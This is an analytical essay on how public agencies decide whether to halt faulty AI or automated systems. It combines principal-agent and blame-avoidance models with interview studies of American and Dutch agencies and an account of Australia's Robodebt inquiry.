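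Suppose a fault's severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The director wants to restrict the system by exactly that amount, and the data scientist always wants ten points more. If she believed exact figures, he would overstate the severity by ten. She would learn to subtract ten, and he would then add more. But he can credibly say "minor" for anything below 30 and "serious" for anything above, and she responds with restrictions of 15 and 65. At a severity of exactly 30 he would like a restriction of 40, which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by using the wrong word. If the gap between their wishes were two points, he could use up to five such categories. If it were 25 points or more, she could learn nothing from his reports.

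The director might do better to let him decide. In the example, the decision she makes after hearing his advice misses her ideal by 14.5 points on average, while his choice would always miss it by ten. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal should delegate rather than ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

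This argument is weaker for a halt, because the choice is usually yes or no. *Accept or Reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) models an adviser who leans towards accepting a project. When his bias is small, the principal follows his recommendation and gets the same result as she would by delegating. When his bias is large and she already doubts the project, she ignores him, and delegating would be a mistake. In this model, therefore, a city loses nothing by leaving the final decision with the director. The model also gives her a reason to listen when someone who favours the software says it should stop, since that person would need unusually bad news to say so.

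People in laboratory experiments are more honest than these models assume. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), managers chose among three projects, and only the workers knew which was best. The two sides wanted the same project in three of four possible situations and opposite ones in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when they conflicted. Managers often kept authority and relied on advice. When they delegated, they ruled out more of the options as conflict became more likely. An alderman who lists the faults that justify a suspension would be limiting discretion in much the same way. The experiment is only indirect evidence about city halls, because its workers knew the truth for certain and a data scientist often does not.

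### A halt decision in numbers

A director may not act on a warning simply because it is uncertain, even if everyone is honest and wants the same thing. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 systems like Westmere's have a serious fault. Staff warn about 80 of the faulty systems and 180 of the 900 sound ones. A director who receives a warning knows only that her system is one of 260, of which 80 are faulty. The warning has raised the chance of a serious fault from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent.

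Halting a sound system causes a loss of h, and running a faulty one causes a loss of r. If p is the chance of a fault, the expected loss is (1 − p)·h from halting and p·r from running. The director should halt the system when p·r > (1 − p)·h, or equivalently when p > h/(h + r). If h is 1 and r is 2, the threshold is 33 per cent. After the warning, the chance of a fault is just below this threshold, so the director leaves the system running.

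The director is right to ignore the warning, given what she knows. If directors halted all 260 systems, they would needlessly stop 180 sound ones and miss 20 faulty ones, at a total cost of 220. Ignoring every warning costs 200.

Now suppose an independent tester examines the 260 systems and flags 90 per cent of the faulty ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The tester therefore flags 72 faulty systems and 18 sound ones. A flagged system has an 80 per cent chance of being faulty, and the director halts it. The total cost falls to 74, excluding the tests.

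| What the director has | Cost of a needless halt (h) | Chance of a fault | Chance needed to halt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning system | 1 | 10% | 33% | Runs |
| Staff warning | 1 | 31% | 33% | Runs |
| Warning and flagged test | 1 | 80% | 33% | Halts |
| Warning and flagged test, heavy blame for halting | 10 | 80% | 83% | Runs |

Slightly different numbers would reverse the first failure. If r were 3, the threshold would be 25 per cent and the warning would justify a halt. The example shows only that a warning can be honest and usually worth investigating but still too weak to justify a halt. A director who understood the data scientist's methods might be able to tell some of the 180 false alarms from the 80 real ones. If she cannot tell them apart, she needs someone else to check the warnings.

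### When blame is lopsided

In the last row of the table, the director has the same evidence as in the row above, but she expects so much blame for a needless halt that h rises to 10, although the city's loss from such a halt is still 1. The threshold is now 83 per cent, so she lets the system run even though it is probably faulty. Only very strong evidence of a fault would change her mind.

Political scientists call this kind of behaviour blame avoidance. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, explain that blame can cost officeholders an election, a career or a reputation, so they usually put avoiding it ahead of their other goals. They often act before anything has gone wrong. They may adjust policies and routines to keep a problem off the political agenda, or share responsibility with others by delegating, spreading or postponing decisions.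 The political scientist Christopher Hood named the first approach policy strategies and the second agency strategies. For example, officials who grant parole to potentially dangerous prisoners often rely on expert commissions to support their decisions.

A halt is hard to handle in this way. It is dated and signed, and a backlog soon follows. If the director leaves the software running, the harm falls on scattered claimants who may never learn of each other's cases, and she can point to the vendor if the harm becomes known. She may therefore expect a lot of blame for a needless halt and little for a needless delay. She also cannot expect much credit for a successful halt, because the harm it prevents never happens. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen in which politicians blamed public servants for failure more readily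 than they credited them with success. Moynihan and Nielsen concluded that officials learn to avoid bad scores instead of pursuing good performance.

Fear of blame can also lead decision-makers to stop an activity rather than let it continue. Hood (2002), in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, recalls that some British Conservative ministers rashly vouched for the safety of beef during the BSE crisis and were blamed for it. The next government, anxious to avoid the same blame, banned beef sold on the bone. The public turned against the ban almost at once and blamed ministers for imposing it.

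The threshold depends on the ratio of h to r. If the director also expected ten times as much blame for ignoring a real fault, r would be 20 and the threshold would return to 33 per cent. Hood, in *The Blame Game*, argues that blame can usefully establish who is responsible, and a city might use it to make directors answer for warnings they ignored. But too much blame could make directors overcautious. With h at 1 and r at 20, the threshold is about 5 per cent, and directors would halt all 260 systems on a staff warning alone, although 180 are sound.

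Politicians also cannot always rely on scientific advisers to take the blame. Hood notes that advisers from a single school of thought are more likely to agree, which makes it easier to shift blame to them, but experts from other schools are then more likely to dispute the advice. An alderman who asks only the vendor's consultants about a fault could face this problem.

A director who cannot verify a warning needs a different remedy from one who fears lopsided blame. A reliable test that confirms the fault should lead the first to halt, but the second may continue anyway and may not want the test at all. When h is 10, a flagged result still leaves her below the threshold for halting, so it cannot change her decision and can only create a record that she knew. If she refuses the test, she stays ignorant, and an outsider would find it hard to tell her from the anxious superiors Thompson described.

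### When staff stop warning

The director's response to warnings also affects which concerns she hears. Suppose raising a concern takes the data scientist a week of work and loses him some goodwill. He will raise it if the value he places on preventing the harm, multiplied by the chance that she acts, is greater than the value he places on that week and goodwill. If she never halts on a warning alone, that chance is zero, so he will stay quiet if speaking up takes any work or loses him any goodwill.

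Staff silence is dangerous because the director may misread it. In the invented example, while staff were still warning, 740 of the 1,000 systems drew no warning, and 20 of those were faulty, a risk of 2.7 per cent. Once staff have given up, the risk for a system that draws no warning returns to the overall rate of 10 per cent. A director who doesn't know that they have given up will underestimate the risk nearly fourfold.

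Staff can have a reason to withhold information even when the director would listen. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent with early information that would make the principal's investigation easier. If he shares it, she is more likely to find the answer and choose for herself. He gains β·b when she does, but gives up e·b, his expected gain from real authority. He therefore withholds the information when β is smaller than e. An agent with formal authority does not have this reason to withhold it, because the principal cannot overrule him. When their interests are closely aligned, the problem disappears, and the agent may even share more with a superior.

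A director may not solve these problems by hiring a better specialist. *Advice and Competence* (2025) describes tensions between an adviser's competence and the quality of advice a leader can expect.

### AI as the agent

The models so far concern people, but in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr treat the AI system itself as the agent to which a government delegates. They identify three difficulties: officials may be unable to assess how the system reaches its results, they may come to depend on it, and people may have no clear way to contest its decisions. A principal wants a capable agent, but an agent much more capable than the principal is hard to monitor or overrule. Wuttke et al. call this the "competence-control dilemma", a term they borrow from earlier work on delegation.

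Standard principal-agent theory fits AI systems imperfectly. Software has no interests of its own, so when its results differ from what officials want, the cause is biased data, design errors or badly chosen goals. The theory also usually assumes that the principal, here the government, can dictate the terms. Governments often have to accept a vendor's standard product, and withdrawing from it becomes harder once they have lost the staff who used to do the work.

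By Aghion and Tirole's argument, a data scientist works less when the director checks more closely. This does not happen with software, but closer checks could still discourage the staff and vendors who look after it, and they would have to report any fault.

Dependence on the system raises the threshold for halting it. If Westmere dismisses the caseworkers who could pick out doubtful claims by hand, a halt does more actual harm, regardless of blame. With r still at 2, the threshold rises from 33 per cent when h is 1 to 67 per cent when h is 4. Once h passes 8, even the flagged test is too weak to justify a halt. A system that works well for years can bring this about, because its success leads the organisation to let the staff go. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success".

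They tested how the public responds in a British survey experiment on AI in tax, welfare and bail. Descriptions of AI that stressed efficiency raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. When the descriptions drew attention to the three difficulties, both trust and sense of control fell sharply. These results are evidence of how citizens feel, not of whether officials had lost control of anything.

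### What the models leave out

The halt calculation assumes that the director is free to weigh h against r, but the law may already require a halt. She has no such freedom if the system is unlawful, or if a statute requires the office to suspend it once certain signs of danger appear. The law can also change her incentives, since a halt that a rule required would be easier for her to defend.

Contracts enter the model only through h, for example as a fee for leaving early, but they matter in other ways too. The independent test in the example is possible only if somebody can examine the system, and a vendor may have kept the right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole assume that nobody can describe the possible projects in advance, so the parties can agree only on who will decide. A city can also agree with a vendor on how to handle the faults it can foresee.

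The example also has a single director, while in Westmere the alderman, the director and the head of IT might all have to agree. If each can block a halt, the person with the highest threshold decides, so two officials who would act at 33 per cent must wait for a third who would act only at 83 per cent. Aghion and Tirole discuss several principals only briefly. They suggest that conflict among principals can make a veto more likely, or give each one more reason to become informed. In more collegial arrangements, an agent may be able to play one superior off against another.

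Finally, the staff in the example have no stake in the system. If they had chosen the software themselves, they might warn about only 40 of the 100 faulty systems and 18 of the 900 sound ones. A system they warned about would then have a 69 per cent chance of being faulty, which is enough for a director with a threshold of 33 per cent to halt it without any test. The other 60 faulty systems would keep running without any warning to the director.

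## Interviews with staff and leaders inside agencies

Staff with a stake in an AI system may be slow to warn about it. In interviews at three American agencies, technical staff were among the strongest advocates of AI, while many of the doubts came from frontline workers and occasionally from leaders. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people how their agencies decide whether to build, buy or drop AI tools for services such as child welfare. Six were leaders (directors or managers), six worked in research and development, two led frontline teams and two were frontline workers. The researchers approached 19 agencies, but only four replied and three took part. Most participants wanted their agency to use more AI.

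### A director who refused a tool

One participant managed developers who had built a tool that scored reports of possible child maltreatment to help staff decide which ones to pursue. A director opposed the tool, and the agency never used it. According to the manager, the director belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent, and child services had once been involved with her family. She wondered what the tool would have done in her case and assumed it would not have helped. The manager thought she was wrong and that the tool would probably have rated her "extremely low risk".

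In this case, a director without the developers' technical knowledge stopped the system they wanted, whereas the director in Westmere lets the system run despite the data scientist's doubts. Officials who do not understand a model therefore do not always let it run. Several leaders and developers told Kawakami and colleagues that persuading other leaders was one of their biggest obstacles, and that successive leaders of the same agency had held very different views of AI.

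It is unclear whether the director was right. The manager's reply concerns one family, and judging the tool would require error rates for many similar families. The director may also have objected to something that error rates cannot settle, such as whether a score should influence which families the agency investigates. She had the authority to decide that. But if she objected because she guessed wrongly about the scores, the agency may have lost a useful tool. The gap between competence and authority can lead to needless refusals as well as needless delays.

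Her decision was also easier than stopping a tool already in use, because nobody depended on this one yet. The case shows that a leader can block a system on her own judgement, but withdrawing it after two years of use might have been much harder.

### Objections from below

One researcher had spent years asking colleagues whom their AI tools were supposed to benefit. The researcher thought the agency built tools to reach its own goals, such as federal targets, and neglected what the people it served wanted. "People are tired of me saying" this, the researcher told Kawakami and colleagues. In the simple model of staff silence, employees stop speaking up when they expect no response. The researcher kept asking, so some people evidently value objecting even when they expect little to change, though a less stubborn colleague might have given up.

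However, the objection was to the tools' purpose, not a technical fault. Leaders have a legitimate claim to decide what an agency is for, so this is weaker evidence of a harmful gap than if they had ignored known errors.

Frontline workers had more practical concerns, which leaders and developers often attributed to ignorance. One developer said that people without technical training learned about algorithms from popular media and saw a "mystique" around them. The same developer complained that staff still feared for their jobs no matter how often the team told them the tool would only inform their decisions. A manager said it was hard to convince "non-data people" that the approach had merit.

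The frontline workers who had tried the tools gave different reasons. One said a tool would be only as good as its data, and somebody would have to make sure staff entered the data consistently. This worker compared the work to "death by a 1,000 cuts" and said that people who claimed staff only had to push a button did not understand it. Another, who had tested a tool meant to help decide whether children in care could go home, feared that lawyers would quote a favourable score in court against caseworkers who knew of violence or drug use in the family.

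An agency could investigate both concerns by comparing how different offices fill in the same field and asking its lawyers whether a court would admit the score. If developers think staff are simply afraid of machines, they will offer reassurance instead, and the data may remain inconsistent.

Trials of new tools are meant to reveal this operational knowledge, but one frontline worker said colleagues ran the tool without really evaluating it. They may have been short of time, unsure what feedback the developers wanted, or afraid of insulting them. An agency could then truthfully report that frontline staff had tested the system and raised few objections. Staff also wanted a say earlier, when developers chose what the model should predict and managers decided whether workers could depart from its predictions.

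The developers may still have been partly right. Kawakami and colleagues reached frontline staff in only one agency, and a contact selected them. Many other staff may indeed have feared for their jobs.

Technical staff can also keep other specialists out. The manager whose tool the director had blocked tried to "stay away from the attorneys" because, in the manager's view, they considered only the risks to the agency and never the benefits to families. Other participants wanted lawyers involved much earlier. If a development manager can choose whether to consult a lawyer, giving that manager more authority would combine authority with technical competence but leave out legal knowledge.

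### When only the vendor understands the system

One city in the study by Kawakami and colleagues bought an AI tool that scored the condition of its roads. A council member noticed that the scores favoured investment in some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked the vendor for an explanation, the vendor replied that the information was proprietary.

A generalist had spotted the pattern, and the city had taken it seriously enough to ask about it. Better escalation would not have helped, because nobody in the hierarchy could explain the scores. A newly hired data scientist would probably have met the same refusal. The city could have stopped using the tool, but without knowing whether the pattern was a fault, since the roads in those neighbourhoods might really have been worse.

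A city in this position can still test the results. Engineers could find out whether the scores were wrong, though not why, by inspecting a random sample of roads in rich and poor areas and comparing their findings with the scores.

In one of the seven American cities studied by Johnson and colleagues, staff devised their own measures for a gunshot detection system because the vendor supplied neither performance evaluations nor advice on how to carry them out. A few of the 19 employees interviewed had evaluated AI systems themselves, and one welcomed doing so as a way to build expertise and guard against selective reporting by vendors. Seven others thought the vendor should do the monitoring. But vendors have little reason to publicise poor results, and if each side leaves the testing to the other, nobody will know when stopping a system is justified.

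Johnson and colleagues held their interviews between December 2023 and June 2024 and first posted the results that November. By then, some cities had begun to ask vendors for more information about training data, test conditions and performance, using questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review.

City staff could ask these questions but often could not make vendors answer. Some vendors would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data, and vendors seldom volunteered basic information. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give residents false information. A procurement specialist said she did not really know what the risks of AI were, and felt she was not doing her job if she could not protect the city from them. Employees like her learned much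 of what they knew about AI from sales presentations.

Some vendors were more helpful. One disclosed the limitations of its autonomous drones, and the city then rewrote its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate. But a city cannot count on such disclosure, and an official in the study by Kawakami and colleagues feared that vendors would respond to stricter contract terms by selling to someone else.

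### Tools that escape review

Many AI tools never reach the people who might ask these questions. Employees use free services, and in some cities they can buy cheap software with a government purchasing card, without a tender or negotiated contract. Companies and universities donate tools, and a city can also "piggyback" on another government's contract, usually without renegotiating the terms. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities acquire most of their AI in these ways. Their interviews make this plausible, but the researchers did not count acquisitions.

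Price thresholds work poorly for AI because cities set them on the assumption that expensive purchases are the risky ones. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have exposed residents' information. Another city ran a trial of generative AI for five dollars. A third sent anything involving a vendor through a central review, even donations.

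Participants in the study by Kawakami and colleagues said that vendors also add AI features to existing software without telling the city, so one project included listing which departments' tools now used AI. Without such a list, the official with the authority to halt an AI system may not know that the city has it.

### Dutch specialists who decide by default

Data professionals can gain power because nobody else makes the necessary choices. For *Governance and Communication of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Jonk and Iren (2021) interviewed 12 officials from eight Dutch municipal organisations, most of them data specialists and one an alderman. Responsibility for developing and using algorithms was generally unclear. One department would develop a data product and another would use it, with no formal procedure for either step. Most participants thought the operational manager was, or should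 be, responsible for using the results.

Senior managers usually became involved when staff raised an issue with them, and otherwise when a problem threatened to attract public attention. One municipality used an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. It found about as many cases as before with 95 per cent less staff time, although the administration had promised to find more. When journalists and politicians began asking questions, the municipality at first gave improvised, defensive answers.

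Jonk and Iren also found that municipalities often lacked the expertise to supervise outside contractors, or did not know how much they needed. However, the municipalities they interviewed were at an early stage of using data science. Only one said that it explicitly used data science, and four had begun trials mainly to get acquainted with it.

Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, interviewed 11 people who had worked on Dutch public-sector algorithms, nearly all in social security. They cite Fest, Wieringa and Wagner, who found that Dutch practitioners felt unable to apply general ethical and legal frameworks to their daily work. This left data professionals with too much discretion over decisions central to public policy.

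Somebody has to choose how to measure a model's errors and decide when it is good enough to use. The interviews by Dankloff and colleagues help to explain how these choices can fall to technical staff. One manager relied on "the technical teams' judgment" about errors and bias, and called the decision a grey area. Another, who had a technical background, said that bias analysis was sometimes too complicated even for an expert to follow. A developer recalled that a municipality had helped to define the measures for a model, but two members of the developer's team made the final selection.

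The developers therefore had real authority over the design, like the designers Bovens and Zouridis described. One developer said the team did not monitor what municipalities did with the results, so after launch the developers might not even have known when to ask for a halt.

Dankloff and colleagues concluded that policymakers and users often lacked the skills to understand a model's limitations. But they interviewed developers, managers and advisers, not the policymakers and users themselves. Frontline workers in the American study gave much better reasons for their doubts than their managers had expected, and the Dutch users might have too.

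### Interpreters in the Dutch police

An organisation may try to close the gap by employing people to explain the system to those who decide. The Dutch police did this with a model their own data scientists had built to predict where and when crimes such as burglary were likely to occur. Intelligence officers passed the predictions to local police managers, who used them to decide where to send patrols. Waardenburg and colleagues followed the intelligence officers for 31 months for their ethnography *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022).

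At first the officers passed the predictions on to managers, who found them of little use. The officers then tried to explain why the model had marked a particular area, but could not work it out. They did learn what managers needed, and their advice became more influential. Eventually, they began to replace the model's predictions with their own judgement.

Real authority over patrols had moved to officers who had no formal authority over them and lacked the technical competence to assess the model. Their advice may well have been better than the raw predictions. But a manager who was pleased with the advice could not easily tell whether the model or the officers deserved the credit, so they would have had little basis for deciding whether to keep the model. If Westmere hired someone to explain the risk scores to the director, the director could face the same difficulty.

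Waardenburg and colleagues attribute the officers' behaviour to the opacity of machine learning, but that seems to be only part of the explanation. The model used logistic regression, a standard and relatively simple statistical method, although the volume of data made individual predictions hard to trace even for its developers. The data scientists also worked in a different building and met the intelligence officers only about twice a year. With more contact, the officers might have learned when to distrust the model, even if the data scientists could not explain every prediction.

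### Answering for a decision without making it

Some workers have to defend an AI system's decisions although they can neither change nor explain them. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI in healthcare, finance and management, but did not study government agencies. Their management group included a recruitment director, a supply-chain analyst and restaurant-chain staff whose shifts were set by software.

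The problem was clearest in banks, where software approved or refused loans and staff told the customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan. He could do nothing but apologise. Two branch managers recalled cases where they thought the software had been too harsh on bankruptcies caused by medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They had little or no way to add this information or change the result.

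Lee and colleagues describe an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes even though an AI system has some or all of the authority over them. The clinicians they interviewed had less of this problem because they still made the final decision. In management, workers could sometimes depart from the software's recommendation, but they had to justify doing so, while following it required no explanation. A written right to override the software may therefore have little value if using it is always harder than following the recommendation.

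A caseworker explaining an automated refusal of benefits would be in much the same position as the banker, although a claimant may have a legal right to reasons or an appeal that a loan applicant lacks. Westmere's caseworker is also better placed than the bankers because she checks each claim herself and can disregard the score.

Despite the title, most of the systems were decision-support, scheduling or loan-approval software, not AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. The interviews also date from 2024 or earlier, since the same researchers published the other half of the sessions that year. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about newer agents, though the bankers' difficulty could become more common if agencies let agents make decisions that staff must explain.

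### Who agrees to be interviewed

Interviews are good at uncovering people's reasons. Developers writing a survey might have asked frontline staff whether they feared losing their jobs, but probably would not have asked whether staff expected a lawyer to use a score against them. Interviews can also show that people in the same agency explain the same disagreement in incompatible ways.

The interviews cannot show how common the gap is. Johnson and colleagues let participants concentrate on the parts of purchasing they knew best, so others besides the six who mentioned trouble disabling AI features may have had it too. The sample was also not random.

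The agencies and staff interviewed were largely self-selected. Johnson and colleagues started with professional contacts, and seven of the eight cities they invited took part, partly because officials were more willing to talk to researchers they knew or who came recommended. Jonk and Iren chose municipalities that were already in touch with the Dutch municipal association about data analysis. Self-selection is a bigger problem in very small studies. For *People, Processes, and Innovation Progress* (2025), Saurav, Mahula and Crompvoets approached ten experts on AI in European public bodies and interviewed three.

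The bias could run in either direction. Kawakami and colleagues suspected that the agencies they studied were more advanced than most in their thinking about responsible AI, so the gap may be wider elsewhere. But employees who are frustrated with a vendor or a superior may be more eager to talk, which would make conflict seem more common than it is. Researchers might never hear about an agency where a data scientist and a director quietly fixed a faulty model together.

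Interviewers also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The manager's account of the blocked child-welfare tool may be accurate, but the director might have described her reasons differently. To find out what the director knew when she refused the tool, a researcher would need the memos and test results she had at the time.

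## Public inquiries into national automated systems

Public inquiries can obtain memos and test results that interviewers rarely see. A royal commission in Australia can compel people to produce documents and testify, so it can often establish who received a warning, when, and how they replied. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined a national system that demanded money from welfare recipients who often owed nothing. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the Royal Commission's overview.

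Such records contain details that a manager might leave out of an interview. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which reports on a later investigation into six people involved in Robodebt, includes an example from October 2014. At 8:36 one morning, an official in the department designing the scheme emailed an analysis to the department in charge of welfare policy. Five minutes later his superior, Mark Withnell, complained that "now we have given away control of it!" The official withdrew the email.

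Robodebt used simple automation, with no machine learning. The Dutch childcare benefits affair did involve a learning model, but people made many of the most damaging decisions. Both cases are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is for directors to understand statistical models. They are still relevant to the competence-authority gap. If officials let a system run whose main fault anyone with school arithmetic could understand, opaque technology cannot be the only reason bad systems stay in use.

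### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australian welfare recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depended on what they earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared these reports with the tax office's figures from employers, which often covered a whole year. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, DHS spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered, a method called income averaging.

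Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. The software divides her A$13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight. In a simplified version of the rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100, so she appears to have received A$200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. DHS demands A$2,600 and adds a 10 per cent penalty of A$260, although she owes nothing.

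DHS had used averaging for decades, but usually with the recipient's agreement or with other evidence that the earnings were steady. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for details. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857, some of them about five years old. It left recipients to disprove the debts, though DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

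DHS had evidence of the problem before the launch. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure includes small differences, so it does not show how many people owed nothing, but it gave DHS good reason to find out before sending any letters.

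### How the legal warning disappeared

The designers of Australia's Robodebt scheme, who were not lawyers, wrote in June 2014 that legislation was no barrier, citing a section of the Social Security Act that allows income averaging only in specific circumstances. The specialists who could correct them worked elsewhere, in the Department of Social Services (DSS). In November a DSS lawyer advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", and a DSS policy specialist called the method flawed. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed on this advice at the time.

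Warnings inside DSS also lost detail as they were passed up. In January 2015 a manager, Andrew Whitecross, sent his deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, an email strongly advising against the scheme. The Royal Commission thought she had probably told the department's secretary (its most senior official) about it, but only in general terms. The secretary read the email at a hearing years later and called it "excellent advice".

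DHS learned of the objection that same month, when DSS sent it a summary. Withnell forwarded this to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD", and his next draft for ministers left out both averaging and the need for new legislation. After DSS objected again, the final minute mentioned legislative change but did not make clear that averaging was the reason for it. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed it on 20 February 2015. Eleven days later, the draft proposal for cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

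The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought DHS had dropped averaging from the cabinet version. That version still included 866,857 reviews, and the expected gross savings had fallen only slightly, from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Without averaging, staff would have had to investigate those cases by hand, which would have taken more than 40 years at the old rate.

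### Warnings after the launch

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, complained to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, quotes her as saying that DHS was asking staff "to commit a fraudulent act". A year later Taylor wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of DHS, because she feared that others were misleading Campbell about how much the work had changed. Taylor retired in July 2017, and The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded.

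Other frontline staff told the Royal Commission anonymously that they and their bosses had known the scheme was illegal, the journalist Chris Johnson reports in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (2023). These accounts are weaker evidence than Taylor's emails because the staff wrote them after the government had admitted defeat.

By January 2017 newspapers had reported many cases of people with wrong debts, and the national association of welfare charities had explained to the responsible minister why averaging produced them. DHS paused the online system that month to fix some of its problems, so it evidently could stop the system. DHS resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in April that the system followed the law.

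The Ombudsman had asked DSS for its legal advice. By then DSS had obtained a second opinion from one of its own lawyers, who accepted averaging as a last resort. DSS sent the Ombudsman this opinion and, when pressed, the 2014 advice as well. It said, falsely, that DHS had since changed the scheme to meet the objection in the 2014 advice. Ministers later cited the Ombudsman's report against their critics.

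The tax office could also have obstructed the scheme by withholding its data. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reports that in 2017 a tax office director asked DHS to "cease and desist" until it gave assurances about its use of the data. DHS insisted on continuing, and Robodebt ran for two more years.

### What stopped Robodebt

Ministers and the secretary of DHS had the formal authority to end the scheme. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but each ruling covered only one person. DHS complied with each ruling and continued the scheme for everyone else. In August 2018 a law firm told DSS in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. DSS never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

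Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, Masterton, DHS recalculated the recipient's debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, rather than defending averaging and obtaining a ruling. On the advice of government lawyers, it also consulted the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, Amato, and the court made a declaration to the same effect. On 19 November the minister announced that DHS would stop raising debts on averaged data alone.

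In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, which is probably higher because it includes people who had not paid anything.

### Did Australia's leaders understand?

The answer differs from one office to the next.

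| Who | What they had received | What they could have done | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee, 2015 | A proposal that omitted averaging and the legal warning | Refuse approval | Uninformed |
| Social services minister, 2015 | A minute that mentioned a need for new legislation | Insist on legislation | Disputed |
| DHS managers who drafted the proposal | The method and DSS's objection to it | Restore the warning | Mostly knew enough and continued |
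| Ombudsman, 2017 | Conflicting legal advice and a false explanation | Question the scheme's legality in public | Misled, with grounds for doubt |
| DSS, 2018 | A law firm's draft opinion against averaging | Seek a final opinion, press for a halt | Knew enough to act |

A lack of technical competence explains very little of this. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy outside the government, recognised the flaw in 2017. His first thought, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, was that "they can't possibly have done that". Campbell had a degree in applied mathematics and another in information science, so she could easily have followed the calculation.

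Campbell told the Royal Commission that she "did not notice" the major change to the proposal and that ministers had not pressed her to make it, according to The New Daily's *Top bureaucrat Kathryn Campbell ‘did not notice’ major robodebt change* (2023). InDaily's *Bureaucrat who ‘took credit’ for robodebt to front inquiry again* (2023) reports that she also admitted to a "lack of curiosity". The Commission did not accept her account and found that she had known the scheme would use averaging and had been knowingly involved in misleading the cabinet committee.

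The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined the same events in 35 days of private hearings. It concluded that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015, that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that both had engaged in corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corruption. Whether Campbell and Morrison acted corruptly is a narrower question than what they knew, so the two inquiries do not necessarily contradict each other, but confident statements about either person's state of mind warrant caution.

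Legal knowledge mattered much more than technical knowledge. The designers seem to have made an honest mistake about the law in June 2014, and DSS's specialists corrected them within months. Later, the lawyers became part of the problem. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes the Royal Commission's criticism of the legal teams in both departments, including a request by DSS lawyers for advice that would justify averaging when others were already questioning whether it was lawful. A secretary who relied on such lawyers might never hear that averaging could be unlawful, even though her department employed people able to tell her.

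The departments' reluctance to obtain a clear legal answer is the best evidence that officials were unwilling, not merely uninformed. Uninformed officials should have welcomed a court ruling or a finished legal opinion. DHS tried to avoid a ruling and DSS left a legal opinion in draft, as officials intent on avoiding blame would do. Government lawyers sometimes settle a small case to save money, but hundreds of thousands of other debts depended on the answer in Masterton. Better training in how the software worked would probably have changed little.

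### The Dutch risk model and the Hawaï case

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit through a division called Toeslagen ("Benefits"). Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money back from them. For years it applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid her own €200 share of the costs might have to return all of it.

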